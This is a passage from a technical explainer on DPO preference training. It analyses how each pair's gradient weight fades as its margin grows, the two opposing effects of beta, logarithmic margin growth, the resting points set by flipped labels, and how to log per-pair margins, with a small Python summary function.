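A positive margin guarantees a correct ranking only if the reference model already ranked the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks such a pair correctly if its loss is 0.6 or less. Any loss below $\log 2$, about 0.693, is enough, because the margin is then positive and the policy has widened the chosen response's lead. If the reference model ranked the pair wrongly, a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The pair in the right-hand column, for example, has a loss of only 0.168.

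The two meanings are easy to confuse. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through a pair of answers that explain quantum entanglement to a ten-year-old. The log-probability of the chosen answer rises from −16.1 nats under the reference model to −15.3 under the policy, while that of the rejected answer falls from −12.5 to −12.8. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.11, and Roitman writes that the model "barely prefers the chosen" answer. This is true only relative to the reference model, since the policy still gives the rejected answer about 12 times the probability of the chosen one.

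### How much weight is left when the ranking changes

If the reference model favours the rejected response by $d$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the gap exceeds $d$. When the gap equals $d$, the margin is $\beta d$ and the weight is $\sigma(-\beta d)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair with $d = 10$ has a weight of 0.27, just over half the starting weight. The pair with $d = 40$ has a weight of 0.018, less than 4 percent of the starting weight.

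Yuan and colleagues call this early fading "premature satisfaction". In their example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1, so the ranking is still wrong, but the weight has already dropped to 0.119. They use $\beta = 1$, ten times the common default. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same log-probabilities would give a weight of 0.45, barely below the initial 0.5. At this default, the problem is serious only when the reference model's error is tens of nats.

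Reference models often rank pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues compared three reference models based on Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even the best, which had already had a round of preference training, gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45 percent of pairs. We can't infer from this how many pairs lose their weight too early, because that also depends on $d$ and $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ in their most controlled comparison of DPO with a modified loss. At that value, a pair loses more than half its starting weight before it is ranked correctly only if $d$ exceeds 110 nats.

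A wrong ranking may also reflect length more than quality. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability. At 0.6 nats per token, 67 extra tokens lower the total by about 40 nats. The 45 percent figure does not correct for length. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how preference training works, but they don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

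Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still rank a pair wrongly, but less wrongly than the reference model did. They argue that a policy can become trapped there because the gradient weakens as training moves through this region. The weight does fall, but the amount depends on $\beta d$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it falls from 0.5 to 0.018 if the reference model's error $d$ is 40 nats, but only to 0.27 if $d$ is 10 nats. The update points in the right direction throughout, so mild errors don't trap the policy in any strong sense.

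Yang and colleagues also write that the gradient is small when the reference model's error is large enough. That can't be true at the start of an ordinary run, when every pair has a weight of one half. The weight becomes small only after the policy has moved far from the reference model.

Whether this fading is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for a pair when the data contain the true share $\alpha$ of judges who prefer the chosen response. Written as a log-ratio gap, their result is

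$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, where 75 of 100 judges picked the same response, the best gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 11 nats, so a policy that starts with an error of 40 nats should end with an error of 29. The pair with a gap of 17 nats has therefore already moved too far. Training settles at 11 nats because the opposing verdicts cancel there, even though their weights are still substantial. For every 100 judges, 75 verdicts with a weight of 0.25 push the gap wider, and 25 verdicts with a weight of 0.75 push it back.

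The formula applies to both DPO and RLHF, whichever response the reference model favours. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods have different objectives when the reference model's error on a pair is large. They accept that RLHF would also leave such a pair in the wrong order, and regard that as the optimal compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model. The two methods can differ when a pair has only one judgement, because DPO then has no finite best gap for it.

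A developer who wants the policy itself to rank the chosen response first has more reason to worry about the fading. Calculating $\sigma(-\beta d)$ before training is useful for that purpose, and the calculation requires only $\beta$ and the reference model's log-probabilities.

### Beta's two opposed effects

Raising $\beta$ makes the gradient coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ initially larger, but makes it shrink faster as the gap $h$ grows. The coefficient is $\beta/2$ at the first step, so raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes it five times as large. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ falls to a tenth of its starting value at a gap of $2.94/\beta$, so the same change lowers that gap from 29 nats to 6. The next table shows the coefficient at several gaps and the value of $\beta$ that would make it largest at each.

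| Gap $h$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta$ with the largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −17 nats | 0.0054 | 0.085 | 0.50 | no maximum; it keeps rising |
| 0 nats | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 | no maximum; it keeps rising |
| 5 nats | 0.0049 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| 17 nats | 0.0046 | 0.015 | 0.0001 | 0.075 |
| 40 nats | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 0.000000001 | 0.032 |

At a gap of zero, the largest $\beta$ gives the largest coefficient. At 40 nats the order reverses, and $\beta = 0.01$ gives more than twice the coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$. With the smallest $\beta$, the coefficient starts low but hardly changes over the whole range.

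The last column comes from differentiating the coefficient with respect to $\beta$ while holding $h$ fixed. With $z = \beta h$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big] = \sigma(-z)\,\big[1 - z\,\sigma(z)\big]$$

For a positive gap, this is zero when $z\,\sigma(z) = 1$, or equivalently $z = 1 + e^{-z}$. The only solution is $z \approx 1.28$, so the coefficient peaks at $\beta \approx 1.28/h$. The weight at the peak is always about 0.218, or 44 percent of its starting value. For the pair with a gap of 17 nats, the peak is at $\beta \approx 0.075$, slightly below the 0.1 used in the example.

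The peak is found by holding the gap fixed, but during training the gap differs between pairs, grows over time and itself depends on $\beta$, so a developer can't use the peak to choose $\beta$. It does show which pairs gain or lose influence when $\beta$ changes. Doubling $\beta$ raises the coefficient for pairs whose gap is below $0.88/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the value before doubling, and lowers it for pairs with wider gaps. For example, going from 0.1 to 0.2 gives more weight to pairs with gaps below 8.8 nats and less to the rest.

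*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same opposition in SimPO, a related method without a reference model. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, so its gaps are much smaller than DPO's and its usual values of $\beta$ are much larger. The paper reports that at a gap of 0.5, the gradient is close to zero with $\beta = 10$ but still active with $\beta = 5$. If we ignore SimPO's extra target margin, the formula agrees with this description, giving coefficients of 0.067 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.38 for $\beta = 5$.

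They state that a larger $\beta$ strengthens the gradients of badly misordered pairs and weakens those of pairs that are already well separated. A pair in between can be correctly ordered and still get a stronger gradient. For example, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 strengthens the gradients of correctly ordered pairs with gaps up to 0.18.

AdamW partly cancels the effect of the outer $\beta$ but not the inner one, so the more noticeable effect of raising $\beta$ in a typical run should be that learning on each pair fades at a smaller gap.

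### Does a large beta demand a large margin?

Roitman's guide gives the opposite rule of thumb. Under this rule, a large $\beta$ needs a large margin, so the policy moves aggressively and risks forgetting what it knew. With a small $\beta$, a small margin is enough and the policy stays close to the reference model.

The thresholds contradict this rule whichever quantity "margin" refers to. If it means $m$, the weight falls to a tenth of its value at $m = 0$ when $m$ reaches 2.94, for every $\beta$. If it means the gap $h$, a smaller gap is enough when $\beta$ is larger, 5.9 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ against 294 at $\beta = 0.01$. The best gap that Chen and colleagues derive is also proportional to $1/\beta$. A large $\beta$ makes the policy move more aggressively only in that the first steps under plain gradient descent are larger, which does not affect how large a margin the loss requires.

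The guide's later advice also contradicts the rule. According to its list of common mistakes, too large a $\beta$ saturates the sigmoid and leaves no gradient. Its table of settings labels $\beta = 0.01$ "very aggressive" and $\beta = 0.5$ "very conservative". Both statements fit the formula, so they are better rules of thumb than the original rule.

Roitman also writes, without deriving the figure, that training continues until the margin stabilizes around $1/(2\beta)$. If this figure is a value of $m$, it would be 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the weight is 0.0067, and 50 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the weight is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Training would all but stop long before the margin reached 50.

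If $1/(2\beta)$ is read as a gap in nats, it corresponds to a margin of 0.5 for every $\beta$. At that margin the weight is 0.38, three quarters of its starting value, so the model would still be learning quickly from a pair with a single verdict. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the gap would settle at $1/(2\beta)$ only if about 62 percent of judges preferred the chosen response.

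## Predicting how fast the margin grows during training

A pair's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value when its margin reaches 2.94. We can't work out how much training that takes from the weight formula alone, but we can calculate it exactly for a single pair trained on its own. In that case, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so learning slows sharply but never stops. In real runs, pairs share parameters and the optimizer rescales their gradients, and the measured margins can be far larger than the single-pair calculation predicts.

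### One pair on its own

One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta h$, where $\nabla_\theta h$ is the difference between the two response gradients. To first order, this step changes the gap by

$$\Delta h = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla_\theta h\|^2$$

Kruzhilov derives the same expression and notes that the squared norm appears because the step points along $\nabla_\theta h$ itself.

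We can solve this after two simplifications. Suppose that $\|\nabla_\theta h\|$ stays constant, and that the steps are so small that training becomes a continuous motion, an idealization known as gradient flow. If the unit of time absorbs the constant $\eta\|\nabla_\theta h\|^2$, the gap obeys

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Multiplying both sides by $\beta$ gives an equation for the margin. Its two variables separate, and integrating gives the solution:

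$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{1+e^m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1+e^m)\,dm = \beta^2\,dt \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^m + m = \beta^2 t + C$$

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) gives the same solution in different notation. The constant $C$ depends on the starting margin and equals 1 when that margin is zero. A pair that starts at zero margin reaches margin $m$ when the scaled time $\beta^2 t$ equals $e^m + m - 1$.

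To convert scaled time into steps, suppose the first step raises the margin by 0.05. The weight at that step is one half, so each step covers 0.1 units of scaled time. The last column of the table shows how many steps the pair would need if its weight stayed at one half.

| Margin $m$ | Weight | Scaled time | Steps | Steps at constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 2.7 | 27 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 8.4 | 84 | 40 |
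| 3 | 0.047 | 22 | 221 | 60 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 103 | 1,031 | 92 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22,035 | 220,350 | 200 |

The fading weight has little effect on training time up to a margin of 1. Reaching a margin of 4.6 takes about 11 times as long as it would if the weight did not fade, and reaching 10 takes about 1,100 times as long. For a well-learned pair, $e^m$ dominates the left side of the solution, so $m \approx \log(\beta^2 t)$. Each doubling of training time then adds only 0.69 to the margin, or 6.9 nats to the gap at $\beta = 0.1$. The pair's loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so it falls in inverse proportion to training time.

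The margin of a misordered pair grows quickly by comparison. Going from −5 to 0 takes 6.0 units of scaled time, only slightly more than the 5.7 units it takes to go from 1 to 2.

The solution also captures the two opposing effects of $\beta$. Opening a gap of 29.4 nats takes about 2,100 units of the unscaled time $t$ at $\beta = 0.1$. It takes three times as long at $\beta = 0.01$, because the push is weak throughout, and almost 5,000 times as long at $\beta = 0.5$, because the weight nearly vanishes long before the gap is that wide. These comparisons assume the same response gradients in every run, but Kruzhilov points out that the path of training depends on $\beta$, so the gradients may differ between runs.

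### The same logarithm in logistic regression

This slow growth is a known property of logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a two-way classifier. Cai and colleagues' approximation, which gives each response a fixed feature vector, turns DPO into logistic regression. A pair's gap becomes $h = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the total change in the parameters and $x$ is the difference between the pair's two feature vectors, so the DPO loss, $\log(1+e^{-\beta\, w \cdot x})$, is the logistic regression loss.

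The data are separable if a single change $w$ gives every pair a positive gap. Such a change usually exists when the model has more parameters than there are pairs, unless some pairs contradict others.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that no finite $w$ minimizes the loss on separable data. With a small enough fixed learning rate, gradient descent produces

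$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \text{a remainder}$$

and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls as $1/t$. Here $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, with $\beta$ absorbed into $x$. Large steps don't remove the logarithm either, since *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds it for gradient descent at the "edge of stability", where the learning rate is too large for the usual smooth analysis.

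According to the theorem, each margin grows as $(\hat w \cdot x)\log t$. The factor $\hat w \cdot x$, which is absent from the single-pair equation, is 1 for the hardest pairs and larger for easier ones. An easy pair can therefore reach several times the margin it would reach alone, because the model keeps moving in a direction that the harder pairs determine.

Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a neural network that classified small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on validation images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Growing weights make the model more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. For the same reason, the DPO loss on held-out pairs can rise while the share of correctly ordered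 pairs improves.

### Where flipped labels stop the growth

Unbounded growth requires labels that always agree. Suppose instead that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts on a pair have the chosen and rejected responses swapped. A correct verdict pushes the margin up with weight $\sigma(-m)$. A swapped one pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m)$, since the margin has the opposite sign from its side. The average of the two is

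$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta^2\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)\big] = \beta^2\big[\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\big]$$

The second form follows from $\sigma(m) = 1 - \sigma(-m)$. The margin grows while the weight exceeds the share of flipped labels and stops when the two are equal:

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is Chen and colleagues' best gap, written as a margin. If the margin exceeds it, the bracketed term becomes negative and the margin shrinks back toward it.

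With 5 percent of labels flipped, the margin stops at 2.94, where the weight is a tenth of its starting value. With 10 percent flipped it stops at 2.20, and with 20 percent at 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, the corresponding gaps are 29, 22 and 14 nats. The margin also settles sooner when labels are noisier. Starting from zero, it reaches 90 percent of its final value in about 30 units of scaled time with 5 percent flipped, and in 12.5 units with 20 percent.

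Logistic regression has the same two regimes. On separable data, only the direction of the parameters converges, but on data that make the loss strongly convex, gradient descent reaches a unique finite minimum (*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, 2019).

The derivation assumes that the training data include both labels for the same pair, or that the model can't distinguish pairs with flipped labels from the others. But a preference dataset usually has one label per pair, and a large model can memorize a few wrong labels. If it does, the data are separable and every margin can keep growing, including those of the flipped pairs, where a larger margin favors the worse response.

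Datasets labelled by a reward model raise a related problem. In the theory behind DPO, the margin should end up equal to the difference in the true rewards. But Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that a reward model always labels the response it scores higher as preferred, however small the difference. DPO trains only on these one-sided labels, so it keeps pushing the margin up.

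Huang and colleagues also give an example of a wrong label. The reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. The pair's margin is therefore −5.5, which would give it a DPO weight of 0.996, almost the maximum.

### Pairs that share parameters

In a real run, each training step changes parameters that affect every pair. With $N$ pairs, and with the unit of time now absorbing only the learning rate, the margin of pair $j$ obeys

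$$\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; \nabla_\theta h_j \cdot \nabla_\theta h_i$$

Each pair $i$ changes pair $j$'s margin at a rate proportional to pair $i$'s weight times the inner product. The term with $i = j$ gives the single-pair equation. The other terms can be positive or negative, and they don't shrink when pair $j$ saturates.

Suppose pair A has a margin of 6 and a weight of 0.0025, while pair B has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Let the squared norm of A's gradient be 1 and its inner product with B's gradient be 0.1. In these units, A contributes 0.0025 to the growth of its own margin and B contributes 0.05. A's margin therefore grows 21 times as fast as it would from A's contribution alone. If the inner product were −0.1, A's margin would fall.

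Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive this equation for the last layer of a model that answers with a single token. In one task, the model answers whether it would say a given statement, and DPO trains it to answer "Yes" to cautious statements and "No" to risky ones. If the model represents two prompts similarly, training on one pair raises the other's margin when their preferred answers match and lowers it when they are opposite. An almost identical equation holds for a pair outside the training set, whose margin changes even though the pair contributes no gradient.

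The interference is strong enough to shrink a large margin. Xu and colleagues tracked 50 training pairs through a DPO run on mathematics problems, and four rose above a gap of 100 nats and later fell back below it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair at 100 nats has a weight of 0.00005, and to first order its own gradient can only widen the gap. Updates from other pairs are therefore the most likely cause of those falls.

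### What Adam and RMSprop change

AdamW and RMSprop largely cancel changes in size that are common to all gradients, so when every pair's weight falls, the updates need not get much smaller.

If this cancellation were complete, an isolated pair's margin would grow linearly rather than logarithmically. The pair whose first step added 0.05 would reach a margin of 4.6 after 92 steps instead of 1,031, as if its weight had stayed at one half.

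*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) supports the general idea in theory. It shows that dividing each step by the size of the gradient makes logistic regression converge to its final direction much faster. The error after $t$ steps shrinks as $\log t/\sqrt t$ instead of $1/\log t$.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that the loss under Adam eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates used so far. Since a pair's loss is about $e^{-m}$, its margin must grow at least in proportion to that sum. If the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, for example, margins grow at least as fast as $\sqrt t$.

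Their proof uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas DPO training uses small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, reaches the same solution as plain gradient descent, so full-batch results don't necessarily hold for small batches.

The cancellation is also limited within a single run. With the usual default setting, Adam's running average of squared gradients keeps 99.9 percent of its value at each step. After 2,000 steps, the divisor is still at least 1.25 percent of the size of the first gradient, even if the later gradients are practically zero. Adam can therefore make an isolated pair's updates at most 80 times larger than if it had divided by the first gradient throughout. If the margin grows logarithmically, 80 times the speed adds only $\log 80 \approx 4.4$ to it.

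Adam also adds a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because practitioners seldom train long enough for it to matter. When this constant dominates the divisor, Adam behaves like plain gradient descent.

Adam rescales each parameter's update separately, which does not cancel the differences between the pairs' weights except at a parameter that only one pair affects. Such a parameter can still receive a sizeable update from a nearly saturated pair.

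### A measured gap of 1,540 nats

Xu and colleagues tested the single-pair equation on real training runs. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 500 mathematics problems, each with a verified correct and a verified incorrect solution. They trained with $\beta = 0.1$, AdamW and an effective batch size of four pairs, and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

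The average gap reached 1,540 nats at step 2,000. Xu and colleagues fitted the trajectory with the curve $u + \log u = at + c$, where $u$ is the exponential of the scaled gap. They report that the curve accounts for 85 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$) and take this as support for logarithmic growth.

The gap is far larger than the equation predicts. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1,540 nats is a margin of 154, and an isolated pair needs a scaled time of $e^{154}$, or about $10^{67}$, to reach that margin. If each step counted as one unit of $t$, 2,000 steps would amount to a scaled time of 20 and produce a gap of 29 nats. We don't know how many units a step is actually worth, but even at a million units per step, the gap would be only 168 nats.

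A good $R^2$ doesn't settle the question. The slope $a$ is free, so the fit tests the shape of the curve but not its speed, and many steadily rising curves would fit moderately well.

Another of their runs, which trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 20 pairs, allows a stricter check. It used two responses to each prompt, the case closest to the theory. The gap was 11 nats at step 50 and 156 nats at step 300. With its speed set to match the gap at step 50, the single-pair equation predicts 28 nats at step 300, or 35 nats if the learning rate rose gradually over the first 50 steps, as in their standard setup. The measured gap grew 14-fold while the number of steps grew sixfold, so it grew faster than linearly.

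In similar runs with 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in one. Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive.

The exact figure of 1,540 is also uncertain, because the main text gives it for step 2,000 but a table of results for several models lists it under step 3,000. Four repeat runs that differed only in random seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats at step 1,000. But even the smallest gap corresponds to a margin of 15, and an isolated pair would need a scaled time of about 4 million to reach that margin.

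### What could have widened it

To account for the mismatch, Xu and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a fitted effective value, which is $\beta/4.4$ in this experiment. This value is meant to absorb the effect of Adam, which they treat as a rescaling of time. They attribute the remaining variation to finite step sizes and interference between pairs.

Even with the fitted value, the predicted margin is too small. The fitted value reduces the scaled gap from 154 to 35, but an isolated pair would still need a scaled time of $e^{35}$, or more than $10^{15}$. In the 20-pair run, it raises the predicted margin at step 300 from 28 to 50 nats, or from 35 to 73 nats with the gradual start, but the measured margin is 156 nats.

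Adam alone can't close the gap either. Under the default settings, its factor of at most 80 would raise the 29 nats from the earlier calculation to about 74. At a margin of 154, the pair's own gradient is also about $10^{-67}$ of its initial size, so the constant in Adam's divisor would have stopped the pair from contributing long before the margin got that large.

Treating Adam as a change of speed also weakens the prediction. Xu and colleagues accept that the speed can vary with the margin, and claim only that the margin grows without bound but slower than linearly. Even this claim is too strong, because the margin would grow linearly if the speed rose in inverse proportion to the weight.

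Interference is the remaining explanation, and one of Xu and colleagues' measurements supports it. The norm of the DPO gradient averaged about 20 over the 2,000 steps, and they report that it stayed 10 to 20 times as large as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning throughout. If every pair had reached a margin near 154, the gradient would have been practically zero. Some pairs must therefore have kept substantial weights, and their updates could have kept raising the margins of the saturated pairs.

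Adam may have helped by keeping those updates large. The margin grew by an average of 0.77 nats per step, a small change for responses of a few hundred tokens. This explanation fits the equation for shared parameters, but testing it directly would require the weights of individual pairs and the inner products of their gradients.

The prediction that DPO margins keep growing when labels are clean held for six further models from several developers, which reached margins between 204 and 629 nats. With IPO, a loss that has a built-in target for the margin, the same models stayed below 8 nats. Both sets of runs used the same kind of optimizer and shared parameters, so the difference must come from the loss.

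### Measured gaps with flipped labels

Xu and colleagues then flipped some labels in the 500-problem dataset. The table compares the final gaps with the formula $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, before and after multiplying it by the fitted factor of 4.4.

| Flipped labels | Formula | Formula × 4.4 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 1,041 nats |
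| 5% | 29 nats | 130 nats | 114 nats |
| 10% | 22 nats | 97 nats | 97 nats |
| 20% | 14 nats | 61 nats | 64 nats |

The formula alone gives predictions that are too low by a factor of about 4 to 5. With the fitted factor, its predictions are within 14 percent of all three noisy results. The fitted factor sets only the overall scale, so the relative sizes of the three gaps still test the formula, and they follow it fairly well.

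The drop from 1,041 to 114 nats is large for a run in which only 25 of the 500 pairs had flipped labels. Some of the drop in this series may be due to chance, because a clean run with another seed had reached only 152 nats by step 1,000. But chance is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the final gap also fell on other datasets. With 10 percent of labels flipped, it fell from 465 to 44 nats on the full set of mathematics problems, from 257 to 41 on grade-school arithmetic and from 160 to 46 on short programming tasks.

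A final gap doesn't show that the margin had stopped changing. At four pairs per step, 2,000 steps make 16 passes through 500 pairs, which is perhaps enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to begin memorizing the wrong labels. The gaps could start to grow again with longer training. Measuring the flipped pairs' own margins would help settle this.

The factor of 4.4 is the weakest part of the account. In the single-pair equation, anything that only changes the speed of training doesn't move the resting point, because it multiplies the upward and downward pushes equally. Adam therefore can't cause the higher resting points in that equation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that interference between pairs can move the resting points, which is why they have to fit the factor and can't yet predict it.

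They fitted a factor of about 1.9 on full datasets and suggest that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Their other results don't fit this pattern. The programming dataset has 374 problems, fewer than the 500 in the main experiment, yet its gap of 46 nats implies a factor of 2.1. In a test on 60,000 pairs with SimPO and label smoothing, which imitates flipped labels inside the loss, the gaps were 21 to 36 times the formula's values.

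A developer can't use the formula to estimate label noise from a measured gap until someone can predict the factor. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap that has settled at 64 nats would imply about 19 percent flipped labels if the factor is 4.4, but only about 3 percent if it is 1.9.

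## Measuring margins in a run, and what published runs show

Xu and colleagues measured average gaps over many pairs, but each pair's weight depends on its own margin. An average margin of 3.4 could mean that every pair has a weight near 0, or that most do while a few pairs remain in the wrong order, with weights close to 1. A developer can tell these cases apart only by recording each pair's margin.

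### Recording every pair

The measurement needs two fixed samples, drawn at random before training: perhaps 500 pairs from the training set and 500 held-out pairs, which the model never trains on. At each checkpoint, the developer computes the policy's log-probabilities for both responses in every pair, with dropout off and with the same length limit as in training.It is worth saving these along with the reference model's log-probabilities, and not just the margin, because they also give the gap in nats, the policy's own ranking and the margin at any other $\beta$. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, calculated gradient coefficients in this way from log-probabilities saved during evaluation, without training anything again. The following function summarizes one sample at one checkpoint:

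```python
import numpy as np

def summarize(pi_w, pi_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta):
    h = (pi_w - ref_w) - (pi_l - ref_l)    # gap of each pair, in nats
    m = beta * h                           # margin of each pair
    weight = 1 / (1 + np.exp(m))
    return {
        "quantiles": np.quantile(m, [0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95]),
        "accuracy": np.mean(m > 0),
        "mean weight": weight.mean(),
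        "share above 0.05": np.mean(weight > 0.05),
        "effective pairs": weight.sum()**2 / np.sum(weight**2),
    }
```

A weight of 0.05 is a tenth of the starting value, so "share above 0.05" is the share of pairs with margins below 2.94. The last entry uses a formula from survey statistics to convert unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted pairs. Since every weight lies between 0 and 1, a sample of 500 pairs estimates the mean weight with a standard error of at most 0.022.

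The first measurement is best taken before training starts, when every margin should be zero. After that, several measurements during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and one at the end of each epoch are usually enough to show the trend.

During the first epoch, the model sees each training pair for the first time, so the pair's weight at that moment should be close to that of a typical held-out pair. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on each pair, and the training margins can grow much larger than the held-out ones. The training sample then shows which pairs still drive the updates, and the held-out sample shows how much of the learning carries over to new pairs.

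A histogram of the margins is easiest to read with the curve $\sigma(-m)$ drawn over it. *ξ-DPO* presents reward gaps and gradient sizes together in this way, but it uses SimPO's per-token gaps. These already vary between pairs before training, whereas a DPO histogram starts as a single spike at zero and spreads out. The left side of the histogram deserves the most attention because its pairs have the largest weights.

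### The weight at the average margin

Suppose ten pairs have the following margins.

| Margin | Pairs | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0067 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.018 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.047 | 5.4% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| −2 | 1 | 0.881 | 50.1% |

The average margin is 3.4, and a pair at that margin has a weight of 0.032, about 6 percent of its starting value. But the average of the ten weights is 0.176, more than five times as large. The two misordered pairs supply 92 percent of the total weight, so the ten pairs are equivalent to about 2.4 equally weighted pairs. If the response gradients of all ten are similar in length, the two misordered pairs also supply most of the gradient.

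Suppose training then raises the margins of the eight correctly ordered pairs by another 1.25 each and leaves the other two unchanged. The average margin rises from 3.4 to 4.4, and the weight at that average margin drops from 0.032 to 0.012. The mean weight across all ten pairs barely changes, from 0.176 to 0.166. Someone watching only the average margin would wrongly conclude that learning had slowed by more than half.

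The discrepancy comes from the shape of the sigmoid. For positive margins, the weight curve flattens as the margin grows, so a pair below the average gains more weight than a pair equally far above it loses, and spread raises the mean weight. For negative margins, the curve bends the other way, so spread lowers the mean weight. Mouiche and Bahi therefore compute the coefficient for each pair before averaging, and note that averaging the log-ratios first would give a different result.

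### What the standard metrics reveal

For the ten pairs, Hugging Face's trainer would log the average margin of 3.4 as `rewards/margins` and the accuracy of 0.8 as `rewards/accuracies`, but neither number measures how much the margins vary across pairs.

Some other entries in the same log have misleading names. `mean_token_accuracy` is the share of tokens in the chosen response that match the model's most probable prediction, so it doesn't involve the rejected response or the reference model. `logits/chosen` and `logits/rejected` are averages of the network's raw output scores, and the margin can't be computed from them. `grad_norm` is the size of the gradient before clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large.

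The logged averages do put limits on the mean weight. Every pair that the accuracy counts as wrong has a margin of zero or less, and therefore a weight of at least one half. For the upper limit, a pair's weight equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$. This function bends downwards, so the mean weight can't exceed its value at the mean loss. Together,

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - \text{accuracy}) \;\le\; \text{mean weight} \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\text{mean loss}}$$

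For the ten pairs, the accuracy is 0.8 and the mean loss is 0.359, so the mean weight is between 0.10 and 0.30. These bounds hold for the standard DPO loss when all the averages cover the same pairs. Label smoothing or an added loss term would invalidate the upper bound.

In the sample log from walkinglabs, the loss had fallen to 0.2103 by step 45. The mean weight was therefore at most 0.19, down from 0.5 at the start, although the margin was still rising.

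Comparing the mean loss with the average margin also gives a rough measure of how much the margins vary across pairs. If every pair had the average margin $m$, the mean loss would be $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and any variation makes it higher. The next table makes this comparison for an evaluation log on AlphaNeural, a site that lists models.

| Step | Average margin | Accuracy | Mean loss | Loss at the average margin | Difference |
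|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.335 | 84.5% | 0.578 | 0.540 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.850 | 82.8% | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 1.143 | 83.6% | 0.506 | 0.277 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 1.281 | 82.8% | 0.484 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1.327 | 81.9% | 0.514 | 0.235 | 0.28 |

The average margin quadrupled in 40 steps, but the mean loss fell by only 11 percent, and the loss rose between steps 40 and 50. The growing difference in the last column means that the margins were spreading out. If they followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have grown from about 0.6 to 1.9. This estimate is rough, because a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give an accuracy of 76 percent at step 50, not 82.

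The slight drop in accuracy, from 84.5 to 81.9 percent, is weaker evidence. All five accuracy values are consistent with an evaluation set of 116 pairs, and in a set of that size the drop would be three pairs.

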